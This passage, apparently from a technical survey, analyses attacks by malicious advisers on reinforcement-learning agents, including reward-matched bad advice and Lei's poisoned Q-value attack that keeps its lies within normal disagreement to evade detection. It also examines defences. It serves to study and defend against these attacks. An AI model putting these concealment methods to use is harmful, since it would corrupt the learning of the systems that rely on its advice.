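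In the first episode, the entry for the bad action stays at 0 because the immediate reward and the next state's value are both 0. The learner then collects the payoff of 1, which raises the next state's value to 0.5. In the second episode, the entry for the bad action becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The entry for the good action is still 0, so the learner now prefers the bad action even without advice.

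| Episode | Action taken | Bad action's value | Good action's value | Value of the state reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, advised | Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, advised | Bad | 0.225 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3, own choice | Bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0.875 |
| First random try of the good action | Good | about 0.9 | 0 | 5 |
| Second random try | Good | about 0.9 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

Left alone, the learner raises its estimate of the bad action toward 0.9, that action's true value, but its estimate of the good action is wrong because it is still 0. If the learner acts at random 10% of the time, and half of those random actions are good, it tries the good action about once in 20 episodes. The first try updates only the next state's value, so the good action's estimate in the start state stays at 0. The second try raises that estimate to 2.25, and the learner switches permanently to the good action. This takes 40 episodes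 on average, and about 4% of learners would still not have switched after 100.

Most of the loss in discounted return therefore comes after the adviser has gone. Compared with taking the good action, the learner loses a total of 16.2 over the two advised episodes, then about 308 over the 38 bad episodes that follow, on average, before it switches.

The adviser causes only part of this. A learner with no adviser settles on whichever action it happens to try twice first, so it falls into the same trap half the time. One bad recommendation raises the chance to 75%, and two make it certain. The average time to escape, counting learners that never get stuck as zero, rises from 15 episodes without advice to 40 after two bad recommendations.

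The starting values matter just as much. If every Q-value starts at 10 instead of 0, two advised episodes lower the bad action's value to 7.225 while the good action's stays at 10, so the learner tries the good action as soon as the adviser leaves. Torrey and Taylor chose low starting values because they made good advice more effective, but in this example low values also do this for bad advice.

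### When one random action is not enough

Recovery is much slower if the learner must depart from its habits several times in a row. Suppose the payoff of 10 lies behind three consecutive choices, and the learner has come to prefer the wrong action at each. The chance of three random departures in one episode is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Once the learner has found the payoff, the rest of the recovery is quick, because it now makes the last choice correctly and needs only two departures to succeed again. If the adviser had spoiled only the first choice, leaving the actions at the second and third tied at 0, the chance of first finding the payoff would be one in 80 per episode.

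Research on exploration without advisers shows that a learner can get stuck even when nobody gives it bad advice. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes a long chain of states in which the number of episodes that epsilon-greedy learners need grows exponentially with the chain's length. For a similar chain of *N* states, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) gives a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected learning time of any strategy that explores one step at a time. This bound is 611 episodes for 20 states and about 537 million for 40. A malicious adviser therefore gains most in tasks where exploration is easy enough that the learner would have succeeded without the bad advice.

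The same difficulty can arise in a single step when there are several learners. If two agents must take the good branch together to receive the payoff of 10, and an adviser has misled both, they receive it only when both depart from the advice in the same episode. If they explore independently at the same rate, this happens on average once in 400 episodes.

### When the damage is temporary

Tabular Q-learning comes with a guarantee that covers the learner in the trace. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, the estimates converge to the correct Q-values with probability 1 in a finite task with bounded rewards, provided that the learner visits every pair of state and action infinitely often and that its learning rates for each pair satisfy

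$$\sum_t \alpha_t(s,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2(s,a) < \infty$$

The first sum means the learner can correct an estimate no matter how wrong it is, and the second makes the effect of random noise die out. (A fixed rate of 0.5 breaks the second condition, but this is harmless in the example because nothing in it is random.) The theorem holds however bad the early experience is, so a finite advice budget can change how long such a learner takes to converge, but not the values it converges to.

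The guarantee assumes that the task stays fixed. When several agents learn at once, each agent's task changes as the others change their behaviour, so recovery is plausible but not guaranteed.

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) reports an experiment close to this case. The learner took the majority recommendation of ten advisers, and in one condition the advisers were "worst teachers" that recommended the action with the lowest Q-value. The advisers' share of control halved with each round of 200 steps. In a combination-lock task, a grid world and a block puzzle, the learner still reached optimal behaviour, but more slowly than the same algorithm without advice.

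These tasks gave a reward of −1 for almost every step, whatever the action, so even the worst advice matched the best action's immediate reward nearly everywhere. This makes Zhan and colleagues' result unusually relevant to reward-matched advice, although they did not set out to test it. Their learner had two advantages over the one in the trace. Its reliance on advice faded on a schedule, which has its own guarantee, and its algorithm plans with the most favourable model of the task that its data allow, which encourages it to try neglected actions.

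### When it lasts

The simplest way for damage to become permanent is for exploration to fade too fast. Suppose the learner in the trace starts with 10% random actions and cuts that rate by a tenth after every episode. On average, it will then try the good action only 0.5 times in its entire future, and it has about a 91% chance of never making the two tries it needs. If it cuts the rate by a hundredth per episode instead, that chance falls to about 4%.

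Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a schedule that reduces exploration slowly enough for the learner to keep trying every action in any state it keeps visiting, while its behaviour still approaches the greedy policy. The learner sets its exploration rate in a state to *c* divided by the number of visits there, with *c* between 0 and 1. But with *c* = 0.5, the learner in the trace would need several thousand visits before it could expect to have tried the good action twice.

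If an adviser keeps recommending a bad action on every visit to the start state, and the learner always obeys, the learner never takes the good action there. No update rule can then learn that action's value from experience. If the adviser answers on only some visits, Q-learning can still reach the correct values, and the learner then loses reward only when it obeys.

Sarsa, the on-policy algorithm, is more vulnerable because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including when it follows advice. Suppose the good branch has a second choice between two doors. Neither gives an immediate reward, but one leads to the reward of 10 and the other to nothing. The good action is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to a learner that picks the right door. If the adviser sends the learner through the wrong door on 90% of visits, Sarsa learns a value of 0.81 for the good action, below the 0.9 for the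 bad one, and starts avoiding the branch, whereas Q-learning would keep the value at 8.1.

Sarsa's estimate is correct while the adviser is present, since an agent that obeys does get less reward from the good branch. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal with random actions in place of advice. In their three-state example, one action has the higher value (75.8 against 74.9) when the agent doesn't explore, and the other has the higher value (58.8 against 58.6) when half the agent's actions are exploratory. Their proof for Sarsa requires the agent's behaviour to become greedy eventually, which cannot happen while the learner keeps obeying bad advice. After the adviser leaves, the estimates can recover only if the learner still visits the branch it has learned to avoid.

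A learner that relies only on advice does worst. Zhan and colleagues also tested an older method that selects among the policies its advisers supply, and it showed no learning when the advisers were very poor.

However, an agent with unlimited access to a bad adviser will not necessarily keep following its advice. In *Ask-AC* (2022), the agent treats asking for advice as an action and learns its value from later reward. When the adviser often replied with random actions, the agent gradually asked less and avoided being misled. Random errors are easier to detect than deliberate ones because some of them reduce reward immediately. An adviser could also keep such an agent asking by mixing harmful recommendations with enough useful ones, a strategy the experiment did not test.

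### Neural networks and skewed experience

A table stores each action's estimated value separately, so the good action's estimate stays at 0 until the learner tries it. A neural network uses shared parameters for all its estimates, so training on one action can change the estimated value of another that the agent has hardly tried.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on choosing its own actions. They paired an active agent, which played Atari games and learned as usual, with a passive agent that had the same architecture and trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose an action during training. The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more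 than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and continued training a copy of it on the frozen agent's play. Although the copy started with a good policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. They traced the failure mainly to the network's wrong value estimates for actions that were rare in the data. More updates on the same data made performance worse. A tabular learner with enough data on every action would not have this problem.

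A learner that follows advice at every step is in nearly the same position as the passive agent, and a hostile adviser can choose which actions to keep out of its data. But the same experiments suggest that the harm is limited. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. A learner with a small advice budget soon generates more than half of its data itself. The risk is greatest early in training, or when the budget covers most of the training period.

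If the network overestimates the value of the neglected good action, the learner will try it and discover the error. If the network underestimates it, only exploration can correct the mistake, as in the trace. These experiments show that networks are vulnerable to skewed data, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with such data, because all the agents were competent and none was malicious.

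Training too heavily on early experience can impair an agent's later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They updated it 100,000 times using only its first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, the agent had not recovered. No practical system would train so heavily on so little data, but a milder version of the problem appeared in an agent updated nine times per step. That agent performed poorly, although a fresh network given its stored experience learned quickly.

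So the stored data were good enough, and the damage was in the network. Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers, while keeping the stored data, improved results. The typical score rose from 501 to 656 in one set of continuous-control tasks. Resetting would probably help less after reward-matched advice, because the stored data may contain little or nothing about the good branch.

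The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers now attribute the primacy bias less to overfitting to early data and more to measurable faults such as dead neurons and steadily growing parameters. If that is right, the number of updates on early data may matter more than what the adviser put in it, and the primacy bias is weaker evidence that this attack works than its name suggests.

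### Learners that store or imitate advice

In the trace, the learner stored no advice, but two bad recommendations still affected its choices for 40 episodes because it kept the experience it gained by following them. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that even a small amount of incorrect advice can be quite detrimental, but that advice applied only to the current step has no long-term impact. The trace shows that the second claim is too strong.

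Bad advice does more harm when the agent stores the advice itself. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that retains and reuses inaccurate advice will not learn an optimal policy, because it never gets the chance to discover a better action. They list maliciousness among the possible causes of inaccuracy, along with negligence, misunderstanding and delay. Their agent reuses stored advice 80% of the time at first, then less often with each episode.

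If the learner in the trace reused its two bad recommendations 80% of the time and never lowered that rate, it would try the good action on its own once in 100 episodes instead of once in 20. It would need 200 episodes on average to correctly value the good action above the bad one. Even after its Q-values recovered, it would still take the bad action at least 80% of the time.

By imitating its adviser, a learner can apply past advice to states where the adviser gave none. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) trained a second network to copy the adviser's recommendations. The learner follows this network's recommendations when exploring, if the network's uncertainty about the current state is low enough. With a competent adviser, this significantly improved learning in three Atari games and let the learner follow the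 adviser's policy many more times than the advice budget alone allowed.

A hostile adviser would gain the same extension without extra effort. The uncertainty check tests whether the current state resembles one in which the learner received advice, not whether the advice was good, so consistently bad advice would pass. İlhan and colleagues did not change the learner's update rule, so the copied advice would mislead the learner's exploration without directly corrupting its Q-values.

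### Honest advice that misleads

Too much good advice can also hold a learner back. In their 2020 study of learners that ask for help, Ilhan and colleagues used a small grid world with an adviser that always took the shortest path to the goal. A learner that asked at every step until its budget ran out benefited from a budget of 5,000 recommendations in a session of 100,000 steps, but its performance collapsed with a budget of 50,000. Learners that asked only in unfamiliar or uncertain states left part of the larger budget unspent and largely avoided this collapse.

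The effect was milder in five miniature Atari games, where sessions lasted 1.5 million steps. Raising the advice budget from 50,000 to 250,000 reduced the area under the constant asker's learning curve by 16–28% in four of the games, while final scores mostly changed less. In *Space Invaders*, the larger budget eliminated the benefit of advice, leaving an area of 124.1, compared with 125.1 for a learner that received no advice. Ilhan and colleagues concluded that learners need enough experience of their own policy, even when their algorithm is off-policy. This agrees with the passive-learning results and means that a learner can do badly even if every recommendation it receives is correct.

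Advisers and learners may also discount future rewards differently. Fachantidis and colleagues argue that an adviser with a discount factor (γ) near 1 will often mislead a short-sighted learner, whose γ is low. Suppose one action leads to a payoff of 1 after one step and another to a payoff of 10 after three, with no reward before then. An adviser with γ = 0.9 values the near payoff at 0.9 and the distant one at 7.29, while a learner with γ = 0.2 values them at 0.2 and 0.08, so even an honest adviser would recommend the action that is worse for the learner.

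The reverse case is a bigger problem for attack detection. An honest adviser with γ = 0.2 would recommend the nearer reward to a learner with γ = 0.9, which would reduce the learner's discounted return by 6.39. Both actions give a reward of 0 at first, so this honest recommendation is identical to reward-matched advice.

Fachantidis and colleagues tested 30 pairings of advisers and learners in Pac-Man, with advice every fourth step and a budget of 1,000. They found no clear relation between the adviser's and learner's discount factors and the benefit of advice. Some honest advisers lowered their learners' scores. One significant loss came from a pair whose discount factors were both 0.2, so a difference in horizon cannot explain it. Playing well also did not guarantee advising well. The adviser with the lowest score, an agent that maximised average reward without discounting, improved every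 learner it advised.

Harmful advice is weak evidence that an adviser is malicious, especially if malicious advisers are rare. Suppose that 1 adviser in 100 is malicious and always does harm, and that honest advisers do harm 5% of the time. Only about 17% of the advisers that do harm would be malicious. A better test would compare an adviser's recommendations with its own actions in the same states. Honest advisers usually recommend the action they would take, however short-sighted they are, but a malicious adviser that has learned the task must recommend actions it would avoid in order to do harm.

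## Poisoned value estimates as advice

An adviser that recommends actions can skew only which experiences the learner collects. If it instead sends Q-values that the learner uses to update its own, the adviser can falsify the update itself. Chapter 5 of Lei's 2024 thesis presents an attack of this kind, with one malicious agent hidden among peers that learn together.

The thesis lists a paper version, written with Dayong Ye, Tianqing Zhu and Wanlei Zhou, as under review at a security journal. It had apparently not been published by late 2025. dblp's *Yunjiao Lei* page, last updated on 22 November 2025, lists another paper from the thesis that was under review at the same time, but not this one. Ye's publication list, *Dayong Ye*, runs to 2025 and doesn't include it either.

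### How the learners pool their estimates

In this design, the learner asks for advice after it acts, not before as in most of the designs described so far. It takes an action *a* of its own choosing in state *s*, receives the reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. It then sends *s′* to its peers, and each peer *j* replies with its Q-values for every action available there. In a grid world, these are four numbers, one each for up, down, left and right.

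The learner averages these replies with its own estimates, action by action, and takes the highest average as the value of the next state. With *n* agents in all, the training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Q_j(s',a')$$

The learner then adjusts its neural network to bring its estimate of *Q(s,a)* closer to *y*. This is ordinary Q-learning, except that the group's estimate of the next state's value replaces the learner's own.

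The agents exchange Q-values because their networks start from different random parameters. Averaging the networks' parameters or parameter updates would be meaningless, but the agents can directly compare their value estimates for the same action in the same state.

Pooling value estimates reduces random error. If four agents make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. Pooling also reduces overestimation in Q-learning, which takes the maximum of several uncertain values and so tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose four actions are equally good and the errors are normally distributed. A learner using only its own estimates would overrate the next state by about 1.03 on average, while one that pools four agents' estimates would overrate it by about 0.51.

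### What the malicious peer sends

The malicious peer acts, learns and asks for advice like the others. It uses the advice it receives to work out how much the agents normally disagree, and then keeps its lies to about that size:

1. The peer arrives in a state *s_m* of its own, asks for advice there, and collects *n* estimates, including its own.
2. It calculates their mean, μ, and their spread, σ_m.
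3. Later, a learner asks for advice about state *s′*. The peer computes its own honest Q-values for that state.
4. It adds β times the spread to those values and sends the result.

The spread is

$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Q_i(s_m)-\mu\bigr)^2}$$

and the poisoned advice is

$$\tilde{Q}_m(s',a') = Q_m(s',a') + \beta\,\sigma_m, \qquad -2 \le \beta \le 2$$

A positive β makes the future look better than the peer believes it is, and a negative β makes it look worse. The peer needs only the learner's state and the advice the peer itself receives as a learner, both of which the advice system already provides.

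Lei calls σ_m a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. The difference affects how well the attack is hidden. If the agents' estimates had a standard deviation of 3, their variance would be 9, and a peer that added twice the variance would shift its honest value by 18, or six standard deviations.

The averaging formula in the thesis is also ambiguous. Lei describes a plain mean, but the formula for the attacked system puts the malicious value outside the division by *n*, which adds it in full to the average of the other values. A second version of the formula has an unclosed bracket. Lei can hardly have intended the literal reading, because estimates would grow without limit even if the malicious peer told the truth. If every agent valued the next state at *V*, the thesis's discount factor of 0.85 would give a target of *r* + 0.85 × 2*V*, or *r* + 1.7*V*. The calculations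 below use the plain mean.

### Four agents and one lie

Suppose four agents rate the best action in the next state at 4, 4, 6 and 6. The ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner has just received a reward of 0, so its target should be 0.85 × 5 = 4.25.

Now suppose that one of the agents is malicious, that it has also measured a spread of 1, and that it uses β = 2. It adds 2 to its value, which raises the mean from 5 to 5.5 and the target to 4.675. The shift in the target is

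$$\frac{\gamma\beta\sigma_m}{n} = \frac{0.85 \times 2 \times 1}{4} = 0.425$$

That is the effect on a single update. It accumulates because the raised estimate becomes part of the advice for earlier states, where the peer adds its 2 again. If every agent's estimates drift together, the total shift approaches

$$0.425 \times (1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.425}{1-0.85} \approx 2.8$$

This is an upper estimate. In Lei's algorithm, the malicious peer doesn't poison its own training, so its unpoisoned estimates lag slightly behind the others and limit the honest agents' shift, which levels off at about 2.2. If the peer had already learned the task and its estimates no longer changed, the shift would level off at about 1.2.

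The lie also undoes much of the benefit of pooling. In the earlier example, pooling reduced the overestimate of the next state's value from about 1.03 to 0.51, but a malicious peer with β = 2 adds back 0.5.

The attack depends on the agents' value estimates differing. If the estimates converge, σ_m shrinks, and so does the false offset that the malicious agent adds. The offset creates some disagreement itself by moving the honest agents' estimates 0.425 away from the malicious agent's, but a gap of that size produces a spread of only 0.18. That spread cannot sustain the attack unless the agents also disagree for other reasons, such as different experience or differently initialised networks.

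### When the shift changes which action looks best

Raising a learner's value estimates does not by itself make it behave worse. If the estimate for every action in every state rises by 2.8, the ranking of actions stays the same, and so does the policy.

A constant shift in the target has the same effect as a constant bonus on the reward, here 0.425 per step, which links the attack to research on falsified rewards. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, showed that Q-learning still converges when an attacker falsifies the costs the learner observes by a bounded amount, and worked out how the falsified costs determine the learned policy. A learner under steady poisoning may therefore converge normally, but to the wrong values. Whether its policy is also wrong depends on how the falsification varies across actions.

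The shift can vary because the peer's measure of disagreement changes over time. Suppose the spread is 1 when the learner updates its best action and 3 when it updates a worse one. With β = 2 and four agents, the best action gains 0.425 and the worse one gains 1.275, so their order reverses if the true gap between them is less than 0.85. But the peer measures the spread in its own current state, which may be unrelated to the learner's options. Over many updates, each action will receive a mixture of large and small shifts, and much of the difference will average out. To reverse a particular choice reliably, the peer would have to choose its lies separately for each state, which a fixed β doesn't do.

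Uneven experience has a more predictable effect. A learner with a separate table entry for each action updates only the entries for actions it uses, so those entries absorb the shift first. Suppose it favours an action worth 2.0 and has never tried another worth 2.3, whose entry is still 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would normally need to try the better action 10 times to rank the two correctly. If the values of the favoured action and all the later states have already drifted up by 2.8, it needs 13 tries. A positive β therefore makes the learner somewhat slower to switch from actions it favoured early, much as low starting values do. A negative β makes familiar actions look worse, which encourages the learner to try others.

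A positive β also favours continuing an episode over finishing it, because in the usual form of Q-learning the final step has no next state, and so no advice to poison and no bonus. In Lei's routing task, an agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 0.1 for an ordinary move. A spread of 1 turns each move into an apparent gain of 0.325, which makes wandering forever seem worth 0.325/0.15, or about 2.2. Reaching the goal still seems better, and would do so unless the spread exceeded about 7.3, which is large in a task where the best possible value is 20.

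With a spread of 1, steady false advice of this kind should slow learning and occasionally reverse a close decision, but rarely make a learner abandon a clearly better action. Larger or more erratic disagreement would do more damage, particularly early in training, when the estimates are changing quickly. Lei reports how much performance fell but not how large the shifts were, so the experiments do not show which of these effects caused the drop.

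### How this differs from reward-matched advice

In both attacks the learner receives its true reward. With reward-matched advice, everything else the learner records is also true, so it is wrong only about the good action it hasn't tried. Under Lei's attack, the learner chooses its own actions and may try the good one often, but it then combines the true reward with a false estimate of future reward.

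More exploration helps less against poisoned value estimates than against poisoned action recommendations. A learner misled by recommendations can correct itself by trying the neglected action a few times. But if its peers keep sending false values, each new try produces another false update, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge to the correct values.

Recovery after the attack is easier, at least for a learner that stores its value estimates in a table. Once the false advice stops, each update at a learning rate of 0.2 removes 3% of a shift that all the estimates share, so a shift of 2.8 falls below 0.1 after about 110 updates of each entry. The learner does not first have to try a neglected action by chance, provided that it keeps visiting the affected states.

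Value advice also gives the adviser less power over any single decision. In the earlier example of two branches with payoffs of 10 and 1, an adviser whose recommendations the learner always follows can send it down the bad branch at once. If four agents average their values, a malicious peer must distort its own estimates by a total of 36 to close the gap of 9 in the average. It could understate the good branch by 18 and overstate the bad one by 18, but each lie would fall within two standard deviations only if the honest agents' estimates had a standard deviation of at least 9.

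However, Lei's peer needs less information than a reward-matched adviser. It can attack with the Q-values it has learned for its own use, without knowing the immediate rewards.

### Does the poisoned advice look honest?

Lei argues that the attack is hard to detect because β stays between −2 and 2. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so Lei concludes that the poisoned advice resembles honest advice with 95% probability.

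The argument for a normal distribution relies on a central limit theorem for Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Under certain conditions, the average of a quantity over a long run of the chain is approximately normal. This does not establish that four half-trained networks' estimates for one state are normally distributed. The networks also train on one another's advice, so their errors are not independent. Lei adds that random exploration early in training brings the data closer to a normal distribution, but the distribution of the data does not determine the distribution of the networks' outputs.

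Even if the values were exactly normal, the 95% figure would not follow. That figure is the share of honest values that fall within two standard deviations of the mean. A false value two standard deviations above the mean is at the edge of that range, and only about 2.3% of honest values would be higher.

The malicious peer also adds its lie to its own estimate, which may already be high or low. In the example with estimates of 4, 4, 6 and 6, a peer whose honest value is 4 would send 6, the same as two honest agents. If its honest value is 6, it would send 8, which is three standard deviations above the original mean. When a peer's own estimates vary as much as everyone else's, a lie with β = 2 puts the value it sends outside the two-standard-deviation range about half the time.

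The peer may also misjudge the range because it measures disagreement in one state and uses the result in another. If the standard deviation of the agents' value estimates is 3 in the state where the peer last asked for advice, but only 1 in the learner's current state, β = 2 shifts the reported value by 6, which is six standard deviations in the learner's state.

However, Lei's argument leaves out an advantage that the attacker has in a small group. Among four numbers, none can be more than 1.73 standard deviations from their mean, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. A learner that rejected values more than two standard deviations from the mean of all four would therefore never reject anything, no matter how extreme a false value was.

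Repetition is the larger threat to the disguise, because a lie that might go unnoticed in one reply would show up in the average of many. Algorithm 5 in the thesis sets β once, at the start, so every lie has the same sign. Suppose honest estimates vary independently around a common value with a standard deviation of 1, and a learner compares one adviser with the average of the other three. For an honest adviser, the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1.15. Over 16 requests, the average difference would usually be within 0.29 of zero. For an adviser with β = 2, it would be about 2, roughly seven standard errors from zero.

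Honest and malicious advisers would be harder to tell apart in practice. An honest adviser's network may consistently overrate part of the task, so such a bias doesn't prove malice. The learner would need to know how large these biases usually are and compare advisers over many different states.

The malicious peer could also change the sign of β at random. Its average bias would then be zero, but so would the average shift in the learner's target. The extra noise might still slow learning, but it would not push the target steadily in one direction. To hide over many exchanges, the peer has to give up most of the accumulated shift of 2.8.

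Lei did not test any method of detecting the malicious agent. In the closest test, the advice was combined using Krum and trimmed mean, two rules meant to resist outliers, and the attack still reduced performance.

### Damage in three tasks

Lei tested the attack in two grid worlds and a traffic simulation, each in a small and a large version. In the cleaning task, agents share a grid with 80 piles of rubbish and 45 obstacles, and an episode ends when they have collected all the rubbish. An agent's reward is 10 for each pile, -2 for hitting an obstacle and 0 for an ordinary move. In the routing task, each agent must find its way to a destination, so useful rewards are rarer. The main tests in both grids used four agents.

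The third task used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Agents controlled the lights at four intersections in the small version and six in the large one, and observed vehicle density near the junctions. Lei measured the number of steps in the grid tasks and the total reward in the traffic task.

Two other attacks served as comparisons. One added random noise to an agent's observed state, and the other reversed the sign of its reward. Each figure below compares results on the same task with and without an attack.

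| Task | Measure | Poisoned advice | Random state | Flipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, small | Extra steps | 57.40% | 24.73% | 27.41% |
| Cleaning, large | Extra steps | 58.76% | 27.19% | 13.27% |
| Routing, small | Extra steps | 148.59% | 29.38% | 109.18% |
| Routing, large | Extra steps | 91.16% | 3.86% | 38.05% |
| Traffic, small | Lost reward | 22.19% | 10.48% | 5.47% |
| Traffic, large | Lost reward | 24.12% | 1.90% | 9.20% |

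Poisoned advice did the most damage in all six settings. In small routing, it made agents take about two and a half times as many steps as they did without an attack. By the end of training in that setting, the random-state and flipped-reward attacks had lost most of their effect, but the advice attack still slowed the agents.

The step counts and the traffic rewards are on different scales, so the table does not show that traffic control resists the attack better than routing does. A percentage change in total reward depends on the task's reward function, so an agent can make much worse decisions and lose only a small share of its reward.

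It is also unclear how much stronger poisoned advice is than the other attacks, because Lei did not match them for size or frequency. Flipping rewards seems to have had a surprisingly mild effect, since the cleaning team needed only 13–27% more steps. An agent whose rewards were always reversed would lose 10 for collecting rubbish and earn 2 for hitting an obstacle, so it should learn to avoid the rubbish. Lei may have flipped rewards for only one agent or on only some steps, in which case a heavier attack would have done more harm.

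The timing of the measurements varied too. Lei says the comparison of attacks used the initial decline in performance, but that the large cleaning result came from the stable stage of the simulation. In small routing, the figures for the two comparison attacks come from the beginning of training, when those attacks were most effective. The chapter doesn't give the value of β or the number of repeated runs behind these percentages.

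The experiments show that one dishonest peer can seriously slow a small group that averages its estimates, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from the steady bias. A control with errors of the same size but random sign would have separated the effect of bias from that of noise. Another useful control would have added the same amount to the estimated value of every action in every state, which in theory should leave the final policy almost unchanged in a task that doesn't end.

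### Larger groups and more attackers

If learners take a plain mean, a single malicious agent should have less influence in a larger group. With a spread of 1 and β = 2, the shift per update falls from 0.425 among four agents to 0.17 among ten. Lei tested five group sizes in the cleaning task and found that the attack weakened as the number of agents grew, most noticeably beyond four. This is evidence that the experiments used a plain mean, since a malicious value added in full would not lose influence in the same way.

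Lei then kept the group at ten and raised the number of malicious agents from one to five. The increase in steps grew from about 11% to over 60%. With simple averaging, five malicious agents that all push in the same direction would shift the target by 0.85 instead of 0.17. If damage is proportional to the shift, it should grow fivefold, which roughly matches the result.

Several malicious agents could interfere with one another's disguise, because each estimates normal disagreement from the advice it receives, including advice from the others. With five malicious agents among ten, each receives four poisoned values. If all of them use β = 2 without correcting for the inflated spread, they will tell larger lies, which inflate the spread again. If honest agents disagree with a spread of 1, the liars' estimate would gradually climb to 5, and their lies would reach 10. The roughly fivefold rise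 in damage shows no sign of this escalation, although the liars could avoid it by ignoring one another's advice.

A larger group offers less protection when the attack does not act through averaged advice. *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who corrupts the payoffs observed by just one agent can mislead the whole group in strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that suitable learning algorithms reach. The attacker falsifies observations instead of advice, but one misled agent can affect everyone because each player's best choice can depend on what the others do. Agents that share an environment as well as advice may be vulnerable to the same indirect influence, and adding honest advisers to the average would not remove it.

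## Defences that choose which adviser to trust

A learner with several advisers can keep a score for each one and ask the adviser with the best score. Whether this stops reward-matched advice depends on what the score measures and on how much bad advice the learner must follow before the scores become reliable.

### Adding noise to the scores

Ye and colleagues took this approach in their earlier paper, *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (2020). Its learners add random noise to rewards, then use the noisy rewards to select their advisers. The aim is to reduce the influence of malicious agents "without identifying them".

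Like the noise in differential advising, this noise comes from differential privacy. Shen (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. Two datasets *D* and *D′* are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set of outcomes Ω,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in \Omega] \le e^{\varepsilon_p}\,\Pr[M(D') \in \Omega]$$

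A smaller privacy budget ε_p (distinct from the reward tolerance ε) gives stronger protection. In adviser selection, the dataset is the list of scores, and each record is one adviser's score. An adviser that falsifies its own score can therefore raise the probability of any choice the learner makes by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε_p is 0.1, or 2.72 when ε_p is 1.

The Laplace mechanism does this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, where it has a sharp peak. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε_p, where the sensitivity Δ is the most the result can change when one record changes.

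Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, so Δ is 10, and an honest adviser has a score of 8. A malicious adviser has earned a 2 but might be able to report a 10. The learner adds noise to both scores and asks the adviser with the higher noisy score. The table shows how often it asks the malicious one.

| Malicious adviser's score | No noise | Weak noise (ε_p = 10) | Strong noise (ε_p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
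| 2, its true record | 0% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10, a false report | 100% | 86% | 55% |

Strong noise prevents a dishonest adviser with an inflated score from receiving every request, but it also prevents the learner from dropping an adviser with a bad record. Because the method treats all advisers alike, it doesn't have to identify malicious agents, but it can't exclude them either.

*More Than Privacy* suggests using the exponential mechanism to filter out a consistent liar, but this requires a large privacy budget ε_p. The mechanism chooses an adviser with score *q* with probability proportional to exp(ε_p *q*/2Δ). If four honest advisers have the top score and a malicious one has the bottom score, a learner with ε_p = 1 still picks the malicious adviser 13% of the time, compared with 20% if it chose at random. Reducing this to 1% requires a budget of about 6.4, which gives much weaker protection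 against false scores.

Each noisy choice uses up part of the privacy budget, and the agents stop exchanging advice when it runs out, which also limits communication. But if the learner spreads a total budget of 1 over 100 requests, each request gets only 0.01. The Laplace noise is then so strong that the learner in the table would ask the malicious adviser almost half the time, even with its true score of 2.

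The article's abstract says that experiments demonstrated the method's effectiveness. *More Than Privacy* adds that, with malicious agents present, the method used less communication than one that broadcasts requests to every neighbour, and performed better, judged by total reward and speed of convergence. Neither account gives figures.

### Which rewards go into the score

*More Than Privacy* says selection is based on "the reward history provided by neighbors". That could mean the immediate reward after each step or the total reward over a longer period, but neither the survey nor the abstract specifies which.

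It is also unclear whose rewards these are. If advisers report what they earned themselves, a malicious agent can perform the task well, report its rewards truthfully and still give bad advice. The learner would need to score advisers by the results of following their advice.

If the learner scores advisers only on immediate rewards, reward-matched advice passes the test by construction. When the match is exact, an honest adviser and a malicious one who advise in the same state have the same expected score, however many recommendations the learner records. When the match is approximate, their expected scores differ by at most ε. Adding noise to the scores does not help, because their expected values already differ little or not at all.

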